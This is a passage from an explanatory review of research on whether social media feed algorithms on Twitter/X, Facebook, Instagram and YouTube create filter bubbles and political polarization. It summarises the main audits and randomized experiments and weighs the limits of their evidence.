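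The tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm were more partisan than the newest tweets and more hostile to the other party, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The writers of the political tweets it chose also sounded much angrier (0.75). After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt worse about the other party (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). They liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service, so it succeeded by the company's measure while choosing political tweets that people said they would rather not see.

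A filter bubble, by contrast, is supposed to contain agreeable material that the people inside it want more of. But the two ideas overlap, because a Democrat's furious tweet about Republicans counts as hostile and may still be welcome to other Democrats.

Another audit of Twitter, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), did find narrowing for some users. It compared what 463 French volunteers saw with everything that the accounts they followed had posted. For center-left users, the algorithm boosted like-minded accounts by 21% and cut right-leaning ones by 31%. With a 21% boost, accounts that wrote 20% of the available tweets would supply about 24% of those that users saw. For center-right users, the algorithm cut like-minded accounts by 24% and boosted those further to the right by 88%. There were only 33 center-right users, and too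 few on the far right to analyze. Across the sample, tweets containing insults, threats or obscenities were 49% more common in the feeds than in what the followed accounts had posted.

### The 2026 study of X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* attracted headlines in August 2026 about an algorithm that learns what people hate. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for party, gender and ethnicity. The participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom. A browser extension collected the posts available from accounts they followed and the posts that appeared in their "For You" feed. A language model then labeled the values each post expressed.

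The researchers compared rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the values a person ranked highest were also the most prominent in the posts, in exactly the same order, and −1 would mean exactly the reverse order. For the accounts people followed, the average was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. For the values that the algorithm boosted, it was −0.15. The remaining comparisons split by party:

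| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm boosted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a repeat of the study, the algorithm's figure was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so "misaligned with users" is a fair description for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

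Epstein and colleagues measured whether posts matched people's stated values, not whether people disliked them. Someone who ranks caring above tradition may still enjoy a post about a village festival. The comparison also appears to use a single set of figures for the algorithm, estimated across all participants. If so, a simpler explanation is that X showed everyone more posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and that Democrats rank these values lower. This would not require the algorithm to learn each person's dislikes.

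The researchers suggest that replies explain this pattern. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27. A post by a political ally with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13. A post by an opponent with a 1% chance of each scores 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.28, so it ranks higher. If the user does reply, the system becomes more likely to show similar posts later.

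This mechanism is plausible, but the study did not test it with an experiment. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, and the analysis of personal engagement covered 961 actions by 149 people, so the reply figures probably depend on about 65 replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) went further than the paper by saying that users engage more with content they disagree with. The table shows the opposite pattern for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies.

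X has since changed the weights, according to Nikita Bier, its former head of product. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that angry replies had been bringing people more "ragebait". X had responded the month before by giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends, which he said cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. He gave no data, but his account supports the researchers' explanation of how the feed had worked.

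Pariser's forecast assumed that people engage only with what they like. Facebook had hidden his conservative friends from his feed because it treated his clicks on liberal friends' links as a preference. If a feed also promotes posts that draw arguments, the same method can bring in opponents, especially those most likely to start a fight. Users of such a feed see an unflattering sample of the other side.

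Showing people what they say they want may produce something closer to the predicted bubble. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person had said they wanted to see similar tweets. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the new feed could not include many civil tweets from the other side, even for readers who would have welcomed them. Epstein, whose group has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by the user's stated values, told 404 Media that such feeds could produce "value echo chambers".

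## Experiments on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and news recommenders

Audits show what a feed contains, but not whether it changes anyone's views (link 4). Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about the other party right after reading the tweets Twitter selected for them, but that feeling may fade by the next day.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics look for longer-lasting effects on both around the 2020 US presidential election. In August and September of that year, it placed invitations to take part at the top of users' feeds. The researchers then randomly assigned volunteers to different versions of the feed and surveyed them before and after the vote.

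### Three changes to the Facebook feed

The most direct way to look for a filter bubble is to turn off the ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this for three months in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom got a chronological feed. In a companion study, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and others removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds, also for three months and with about 23,000 Facebook users. Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment on like-minded sources over roughly the same months.

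The first two columns of figures below show how much of the Facebook feed came from each kind of source. The figures for the chronological feed and the feed without reshares come from Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The last column is calculated from the first two and leaves out sources in the political middle.

| Facebook feed | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources | Like-minded share of the two combined |
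|---|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% | 72% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 72% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 72% |
| Like-minded sources ranked lower | 36.2% | 27.9% | 56% |

Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 5.6 points more like-minded content, which is a small filter bubble. But it also showed more opposing content and less from sources in the middle, so the balance between like-minded and opposing content hardly changed. Only the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues changed that balance much. On a typical day, the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while the treated group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

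On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both Facebook and Instagram. Without reshares, people saw less political news and knew less about current events. Andrew Guess explained in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that reshared content came more often from trustworthy than untrustworthy sources.

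None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization, either in feelings about the parties (affective polarization) or in opinions on issues. Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, put any effect on affective polarization in the three Facebook experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations. He complained in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that most of the discussion had been about whether there was "an effect" rather than how large an effect the studies could have missed.

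The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues was large enough to detect very small effects. Its *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size will usually detect, was 0.019 standard deviations for affective polarization, or about half a degree on a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. Seven of the eight main estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, for how consistently people favored their own side's candidates, was less precise. It was 0.056, which would mean that people who saw less like-minded content had become slightly more partisan.

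The effects may have been small partly because Facebook showed people little politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7%. The treatment removed about 51 like-minded posts a day. If the same share of those posts was political, it removed only three or four political posts a day.

People's own choices also worked against the treatment. Those who saw fewer like-minded posts engaged at a higher rate with the ones they did see. They saw more posts from opposing sources but were less likely to engage with each one.

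*New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* describes numerical predictions that one outside researcher made before the results came out. For polarization and similar survey measures, most of the predictions fell within the studies' 95% confidence intervals, with two exceptions in the reshares experiment. The small effects could therefore be foreseen, at least by someone predicting a specific change over a specific period.

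Political ads are also personalized. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), from the same project, covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political ads for the six weeks before the election. Campaigns had aimed most presidential ads at their own supporters, so the treatment mainly removed ads that users were likely to agree with. Removing them also had no detectable effect on polarization.

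### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, ran a more drastic test by removing the whole service. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the service. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first of those weeks, so the groups differed for five weeks.

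On any given day, 15% to 20% of the people paid to stay off the service for six weeks still used it, compared with about 90% before the experiment. The researchers adjusted for this, so their results estimate the effect of staying away completely and are somewhat larger than intention-to-treat effects.

Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.062 to almost zero. Leaving Instagram lowered it by an estimated 0.030, with an interval that included zero. Neither result met the stricter standard the researchers had set because they were testing many outcomes. For issue polarization, they could rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

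The paper describes these effects as close to zero, but they look less trivial when compared with the long-term growth in polarization. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the Facebook estimate is right, leaving the platform for five weeks undid about a year and a half of that growth. The true effect could be zero, or as much as three years' worth.

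The surveys did detect other effects. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on knowledge of recent news and took part less in politics, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. The small polarization results are therefore less likely to be due only to crude surveys or to people ignoring the instructions.

However, leaving Facebook is an imprecise test of the filter bubble, because it removes opposing views along with agreeable ones. People also had many other sources of political information. Both groups in the Facebook and Instagram experiments reported getting it about 26 times a week, and leaving either service reduced that by only about one time a week.

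An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Iyer reports that leaving Facebook increased polarization among strong Democrats and may have reduced it among strong Republicans, although the second result was not statistically significant.

An earlier experiment found a larger effect on polarization. Before the 2018 midterm elections, researchers randomly assigned some of 2,897 Facebook users to leave the service for about a month. Leaving reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 standard deviations, but this change was not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues suggest two explanations for the different result in 2020. Voters hear about politics everywhere during a presidential election, so leaving Facebook may matter less, and the two surveys asked about different issues. Nobody has established which explanation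 is right, so the 2018 result remains evidence that Facebook can sometimes increase disagreement.

### Building the bubble on purpose

The Facebook experiments tried to make feeds less one-sided or removed them altogether. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, partly for ethical reasons, because increasing it would have risked polarizing thousands of people. But Pariser warned about an algorithm that adds agreeable content, and the one-way result of the X experiment suggests that adding such content may have a larger effect than reducing it.

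Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, created a bubble on a website they had built to look like YouTube. They ran four experiments between 2021 and 2024 with a total of 8,883 Americans. The first three worked like this:

1. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and the researchers sorted them into liberals, moderates and conservatives on that issue.
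2. About a week later, each participant watched a first video. Liberals and conservatives got one from their own side, while moderates got one from a randomly chosen side.
3. The site then offered four videos, taken from YouTube's real recommendations. The balanced version offered two from each side. The slanted version offered three from the same side as the video the participant had just watched and one from the other side.
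4. Participants chose one, and this continued until they had watched up to five videos. They then answered the questions again.

The average session lasted 23 minutes. Slanted recommendations raised the share of watched videos that came from the viewer's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Political attitudes mostly stayed the same. The three experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). An effect of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

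Two of the twelve comparisons of attitudes on the issue itself were exceptions, both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Both shifts are in the direction Pariser's account would predict, but they are weak evidence because neither appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue.

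The bubble was also fairly easy to leave, because the slant followed the last video and one choice from the other side reversed it. For someone who starts with a liberal video and picks at random, the chance of a liberal video is 75% on the first choice, then about 63%, 56% and 53%. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% under balanced recommendations. Over four choices, the increases of 6 and 12 points amount to about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives. A system that used months of viewing history could produce a far more persistent slant.

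The choice of first video had a clearer effect. Under slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. Under balanced recommendations, the two groups did not differ detectably. A filter bubble, where the first step determines what comes next, would produce roughly this pattern. However, a significant difference under slanted recommendations and a non-significant one under balanced recommendations do not prove that the first video's effect depended on the type of recommendations. Comparing slanted and balanced recommendations directly is a better test, and for moderates it showed a shift in only one of six cases.

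The fourth experiment tested Tufekci's "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. The 1,032 participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect, but moderates' opinions shifted modestly toward whichever side's videos they watched.

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) found more support for the forecast. *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* reports their experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States, who used working news recommenders that chose articles based on each user's politics and interest in politics. In both countries, a recommender biased toward users' own views increased ideological polarization among political moderates. It did not increase affective polarization.

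That is direct evidence for link 4, since personalized selection changed people's opinions. The finding applies only to moderates, and subgroup findings are often less reliable than overall ones, but it appeared in two countries, so chance is a less likely explanation. It does not contradict the Facebook results, because Ludwig and colleagues' recommenders delivered only news, which was a small part of the Facebook feed, and the biased one added agreeable material instead of removing it.

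Ludwig and colleagues also tested a politically balanced recommender as a remedy. In Germany, it made moderates less hostile to the other side than a random selection of news did, but it made people with extreme views more hostile. Showing everyone balanced news might therefore barely change average hostility while increasing it among users with extreme views.

*Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024) describes an earlier Facebook experiment in which researchers encouraged users to subscribe to news outlets with a particular slant, then surveyed 17,635 of them. News from the other side reduced affective polarization, but only by about one point on a 100-point scale, and the outlets' slant had no detectable effect on political opinions. Ludwig and colleagues found the opposite with their biased recommender, which affected opinions but not feelings. Facebook's algorithm also limited how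 many posts from opposing outlets people saw.

### Meta's role and the emergency changes

Critics of the 2020 studies pointed out that Meta had helped to investigate itself. Meta drew the samples, supplied the data and employed some of the researchers. As safeguards under the agreement, Meta did not pay the academics, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. The researchers registered their analysis plans before they had the data. Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not block publication.

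Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whom the project had asked to observe its work, called the studies "rigorous" and "carefully checked", but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. This is a stronger reason to ask which experiments nobody ran, such as one that made feeds more partisan, than to doubt the results of the completed ones. Liu and colleagues, who built their own site and so didn't need a platform's cooperation, also found little effect on attitudes.

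Meta's public summary went further than the results. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization. His statement does not mention duration. The experiments showed that three months of particular changes had little effect on people who already used the services.

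A more technical dispute is about the algorithm that the chronological feed was compared with. Around the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these emergency changes reduced misinformation in the control group, an effect that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for.

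To see why this matters, suppose that untrustworthy sources normally supply 5% of posts in both feeds. If emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's figure to 3%, researchers will find that the chronological feed contains two-thirds more untrustworthy content. They may conclude that ranking protects people from misinformation, although in normal times it makes no difference. (These figures are invented.)

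The journal *Science* published the criticism with its own editorial, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. A *Science* editor said the paper didn't need a correction but worried that people would cite it before the coming election. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions.

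The criticism weakens the findings on misinformation more than those on polarization. It still matters for polarization, because switching off the algorithm may have less effect when emergency changes have already toned it down. But those changes cannot explain why attitudes stayed the same when Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by a third. They also cannot fully explain the deactivation results, because Meta seems to have introduced them about two weeks before the election, roughly three weeks into the five-week deactivation. Cunningham adds that Facebook had already reduced partisan content before the experiments began. All the 2020 results therefore come from an unusually tense election, when Facebook was showing less partisan content than usual.

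### Weeks, years and settled opinions

Small effects in short experiments may be compatible with a large effect on the country, as Cunningham tried to show with rough numbers. Affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Cunningham took an experimental effect of 0.03 standard deviations to reflect about six weeks of changes to part of one person's feed. After allowing for longer use, larger changes and effects on friends and family, he guessed that the total effect was 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. At 20 times, the total would be 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the growth.

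But the 0.03 is an upper limit, so the true short-term effect could be zero, and multiplying it by twenty would still give zero. Cunningham himself doubts that social media caused most of the growth in polarization, partly because polarization had been rising for twenty years before social media existed.

If Facebook gradually fixes people's views, newer users should respond more to a change in the feed than people who joined long ago. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference by years on Facebook, and none by age. In their main tests of other subgroups, including people with extreme views and people who saw the most like-minded content, none of 272 estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A slow effect could still exist if even the newest users had been on Facebook long enough for it to happen.

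This objection applies more strongly to the study by Liu and colleagues, in which exposure lasted 23 minutes rather than three months. They reply that most persuasion experiments are even shorter. In a decade of comparable studies published in *PNAS*, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and videos averaging 52 seconds have changed people's views on immigration and welfare. If recommendations strongly persuaded people in the way these videos did, 23 minutes should have been enough to detect the effect. This argument does not apply to slow changes in habits, such as following new channels and gradually losing interest in others.

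Another objection is that adults have already made up their minds. Neil Malhotra, a coauthor of the Meta studies, said in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that "attitudes are very sticky". A different mix of posts in October 2020 was unlikely to change many voters' views of Donald Trump. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by including the minimum wage, which divides the parties less than gun control. Their only two exceptions were on the minimum wage, and Ludwig and colleagues found their effect among moderates. Personalization may therefore have more influence where opinions are less settled.

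That would be a problem for the forecasters' predictions, because people with weak opinions are the easiest to move, but many of them may see too little political content for a recommender to build a bubble around them. People who follow politics closely see much more of it but have firmer views. The experiments provide the least evidence about teenagers, who are still forming their opinions, because the Meta studies included only adults. However, the deactivation study also found that leaving Instagram had no significant effect on polarization among its younger adult users.

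Finally, these experiments changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends, the journalists they read and the politicians they voted for still used the normal algorithm. People with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends who had found the material through a ranked one. If YouTube changed its recommendations for everyone, creators would start making different videos, but Liu and colleagues' participants chose from existing videos.

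This objection is strongest for Sunstein's prediction that like-minded people become more extreme by talking to one another. Someone watching five videos alone isn't talking to anyone, and Facebook users whose feeds changed could still argue with their friends elsewhere. Pariser's prediction of a separate bubble around each user depends less on other people, so experiments on individuals are a fairer test of it.

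## Experiments on X

Most of the Facebook and Instagram experiments took something away from people who had used the service for years. On X, researchers could test the opposite change, because in 2023 users could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For You", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier and colleagues could therefore find people who normally used the chronological feed and switch them to the algorithmic one.

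The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person had been using. They then paid everyone to spend about seven weeks of that summer on a feed chosen at random. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who completed it, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. About half of each group had to switch feeds while the rest stayed, so the study could test the effect of switching in either direction.

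| | Chronological before, stayed | Chronological before, switched | Algorithmic before, stayed | Algorithmic before, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

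(The first row is an average score, because a participant could share some Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, but not others.)

Switching the algorithm on raised agreement with Republican priorities by 4.7 points. It raised the share who considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points. Switching it off did not measurably change any of these answers.

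The evidence that switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects is fairly strong. On the combined index of questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right. If switching it off had undone this, its effect would have been about −0.12, but it was +0.02. A rough calculation from the published results gives a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect of switching off, which rules out a full reversal.

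Philine Widmer, a co-author, told PsyPost (2026) that the team had expected the algorithm to have some effect but was surprised to find one in only one direction of the switch.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization. For switching the algorithm on, the combined estimate for the two outcomes rules out effects much above 0.04 standard deviations. But it covers only 3,337 people, about the number who called themselves Democrats or Republicans, so it provides little evidence about independents. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues can move within weeks, while party identity may take much longer.

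### A push in one direction

A filter bubble divides people by showing each side more content from its own side. Gauthier and colleagues could check whether X did this because some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see on each feed. A language model then labeled the posts.

The algorithm favored popular posts. Those it showed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts by news organizations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal posts, rising from 14.6% to 17.1% while liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

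On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents taken together. A filter bubble would also have shown Republicans more conservative material, but it would have shown Democrats less. Instead, the algorithm made Democrats' feeds slightly less one-sided. Activists' posts did fit Pariser's prediction a little, because in both groups the algorithm gave the larger boost to activists on the user's own side.

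The difference matters for link 5, the claim that society becomes more divided. Suppose the average Democrat scores 30 and the average Republican 70 on a 100-point scale of conservatism. A filter bubble might move them to 25 and 75, widening the gap from 40 points to 50. A feed that pushed everyone five points to the right would move them to 35 and 75, making the country more conservative but leaving the gap at 40.

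However, the shift on X apparently came from Republicans and independents. When Gauthier and colleagues split their sample by party, Democrats' views hardly moved. In the example, that would put the parties at 30 and 75, a gap of 45. A one-directional feed can therefore push the parties apart on issues if only one side finds it persuasive. The sample was too small to test this reliably, and the null result on affective polarization doesn't rule it out or confirm it, because affective polarization concerns feelings about the parties rather than positions on issues.

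### Why switching off did not undo it

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. A user who likes one of these posts may follow its author, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Switching the algorithm off stops new suggestions, but the user still follows the accounts found through earlier ones.

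Several of their findings fit this account. The researchers could collect lists of followed accounts for 556 users who started on the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. The researchers also looked at what these users would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5), or about 60% higher, for users who had switched than for those who never had. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

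People also rarely unfollow accounts. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked about 900,000 followers of Twitter accounts that spread false health claims. Only 0.52% of these follower ties ended each month. At that rate, about 94% would last a year.

If followed accounts keep an effect going, unfollowing them should weaken it. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which X users were paid to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. Their feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. This supports the idea that individual follows matter, but it only indirectly supports the explanation of the 2023 X result, because the algorithm did not change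 feelings toward the other party in that experiment.

Following also better explains why the shift lasted than how large it was. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, less than the change in opinion on any of the three topics. Some people who already followed such accounts may have added more, but others probably changed their minds simply because of what the algorithm showed them. Nobody has directly tested how much of the shift new follows caused.

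People had chosen their original feed, so the asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the users in the two experiments. Those who had used the chronological feed were somewhat older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for such traits, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. A desire for control, for example, might lead someone both to avoid the algorithm and to react differently to it. Random assignment guards against bias from such differences in the estimate of the algorithm's effect on earlier chronological users, but not in the comparison between those users and everyone else.

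### What an off switch can miss

Suppose an algorithm has led a woman to follow activists whose posts moved her from 50 to 54 on a conservatism scale. If she switches to a chronological feed but still sees those activists and stays at 54, researchers will record an effect of zero.

An experiment that only switches an algorithm off therefore shows what would happen if the service dropped it now, but not what effects it has already had. The Meta study of chronological feeds had this limitation because all its participants already used Facebook or Instagram. Its null result is therefore weaker evidence against link 4, the step from exposure to attitudes, than it seemed in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on opinions when they switched X's algorithm off. If they had run only that half of their experiment, they might have concluded that the algorithm had no political influence.

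This doesn't mean that Facebook's algorithm had a hidden effect. To find out, researchers would have to switch ranking on for people who had never had it, and there are few such people on Facebook.

The argument also applies less to the other Meta experiments. Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources even when users had chosen to follow them, so earlier follows could not keep the feed as it was. People who were paid to leave Facebook no longer saw the accounts they followed there at all. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook in 2020 also reduced reported support for Trump, as one would expect from their own result, although that effect did not meet the significance threshold set in advance.

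Another likely reason for the difference between the platforms is that about half of the posts in the X feeds were political, a far higher share than on Facebook in 2020. A change in ranking on X would therefore affect a larger number of political posts.

### How much weight the result can bear

The main effects come from two groups of about 600 people each, so the estimates are imprecise. The true increase in the share who found the Trump investigations unacceptable could be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points. The combined index is stronger evidence than any single question, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only about four times in a thousand.

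The experiment relied on participants to report their opinions and, in most cases, whether they had stayed on their assigned feed. The browser extension allowed a partial check, and 89% of the people who ran it were on the right feed. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the communication researcher Judith Möller called the experiment very careful but found it striking that people who had to change feeds dropped out more often. The difference was small, with 22.7% of them dropping out compared with 20.9% of the others, and Gauthier and colleagues found that it could not explain their results.

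Möller was less surprised by the findings than the researchers were. Communication scholars have long known that media coverage in newspapers, on television or in a feed affects which issues people consider important. She thought effects on party identification or basic values were much less likely. She considered an effect on conservative attitudes, such as views of the war in Ukraine, a rarer finding. She was most concerned about the drop in posts from news organizations, because it meant that people on the algorithmic feed saw less material that journalists had checked.

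In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. The most engaging political posts in the United States in 2023 were conservative, and the same system could favor another side in a country where that side attracts more reactions. On this reading, the result does not contradict the Meta studies, and its rightward direction is specific to the United States in 2023. The experiment cannot distinguish this effect from a deliberate preference by the company. It took place after Elon Musk bought the platform but a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content under the previous owners.

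It is also unknown how long the effect lasts or whether it grows. In the table, people who had switched to the algorithm gave answers after seven weeks that were close to those of people who had used it all along. The effect may therefore appear quickly and then level off, but the two groups differed in other ways and the similarity could be a coincidence. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, of the Technical University of Dresden, told Stieler, in *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, that judging long-term effects would take much larger field experiments. Those would require either cooperation from the platforms, which he did not expect, or independent platforms built for research.

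Even a small effect on X's users could reach people who never use it. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that about 21% of American adults say they use X. Journalists and politicians are heavily represented among its users and bring topics from X into newspapers and parliaments.

### When opposing views harden people

A 2017 experiment cast doubt on the assumption, shared by most early forecasters, that contact with the other side makes people more moderate. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign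 groups on the opposing side, but participants did not know this when they agreed.

Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but chance could easily have produced that change. The estimated effect was 0.60 points for Republicans who paid the closest attention to the account, but that group had only 53 people.

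Bail and colleagues warned against concluding that opposing views always backfire. Their account reposted prominent political figures, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, so Republicans who followed it saw the other side's most partisan voices. They also could not rule out that more political content of *any* kind had shifted the Republicans' views. The X experiment gives some reason to take that possibility seriously, because the people whose views shifted were again mainly on the right and moved further right, although the material added to their feeds was different.

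Later studies have not shown a general backfire effect. In the Facebook experiment on news subscriptions, outlets from the other side made people slightly less hostile. The users whom Nyhan and colleagues studied saw more opposing sources, but their attitudes did not measurably change. The 2018 result is still a reason for caution about remedies. Sunstein's proposal that partisan websites link to their opponents would have exposed people to more of the other side, but might not have increased agreement.

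### Hostility as the active ingredient

Those experiments varied whose posts people saw, while Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of what people saw by reordering posts. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they studied 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. They worked without the company's help, using a browser extension that intercepted each feed and rearranged it before the user saw it.

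The 2024 preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, sets out the method. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension did one of two things for seven days:

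- For some of the 727 people in the first experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number they saw by 91%.
- For some of the 529 people in the second, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day, in line with the user's own politics, which raised the number they saw by 23%.

The control group in each experiment kept its normal feed. The day after the study, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree thermometer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

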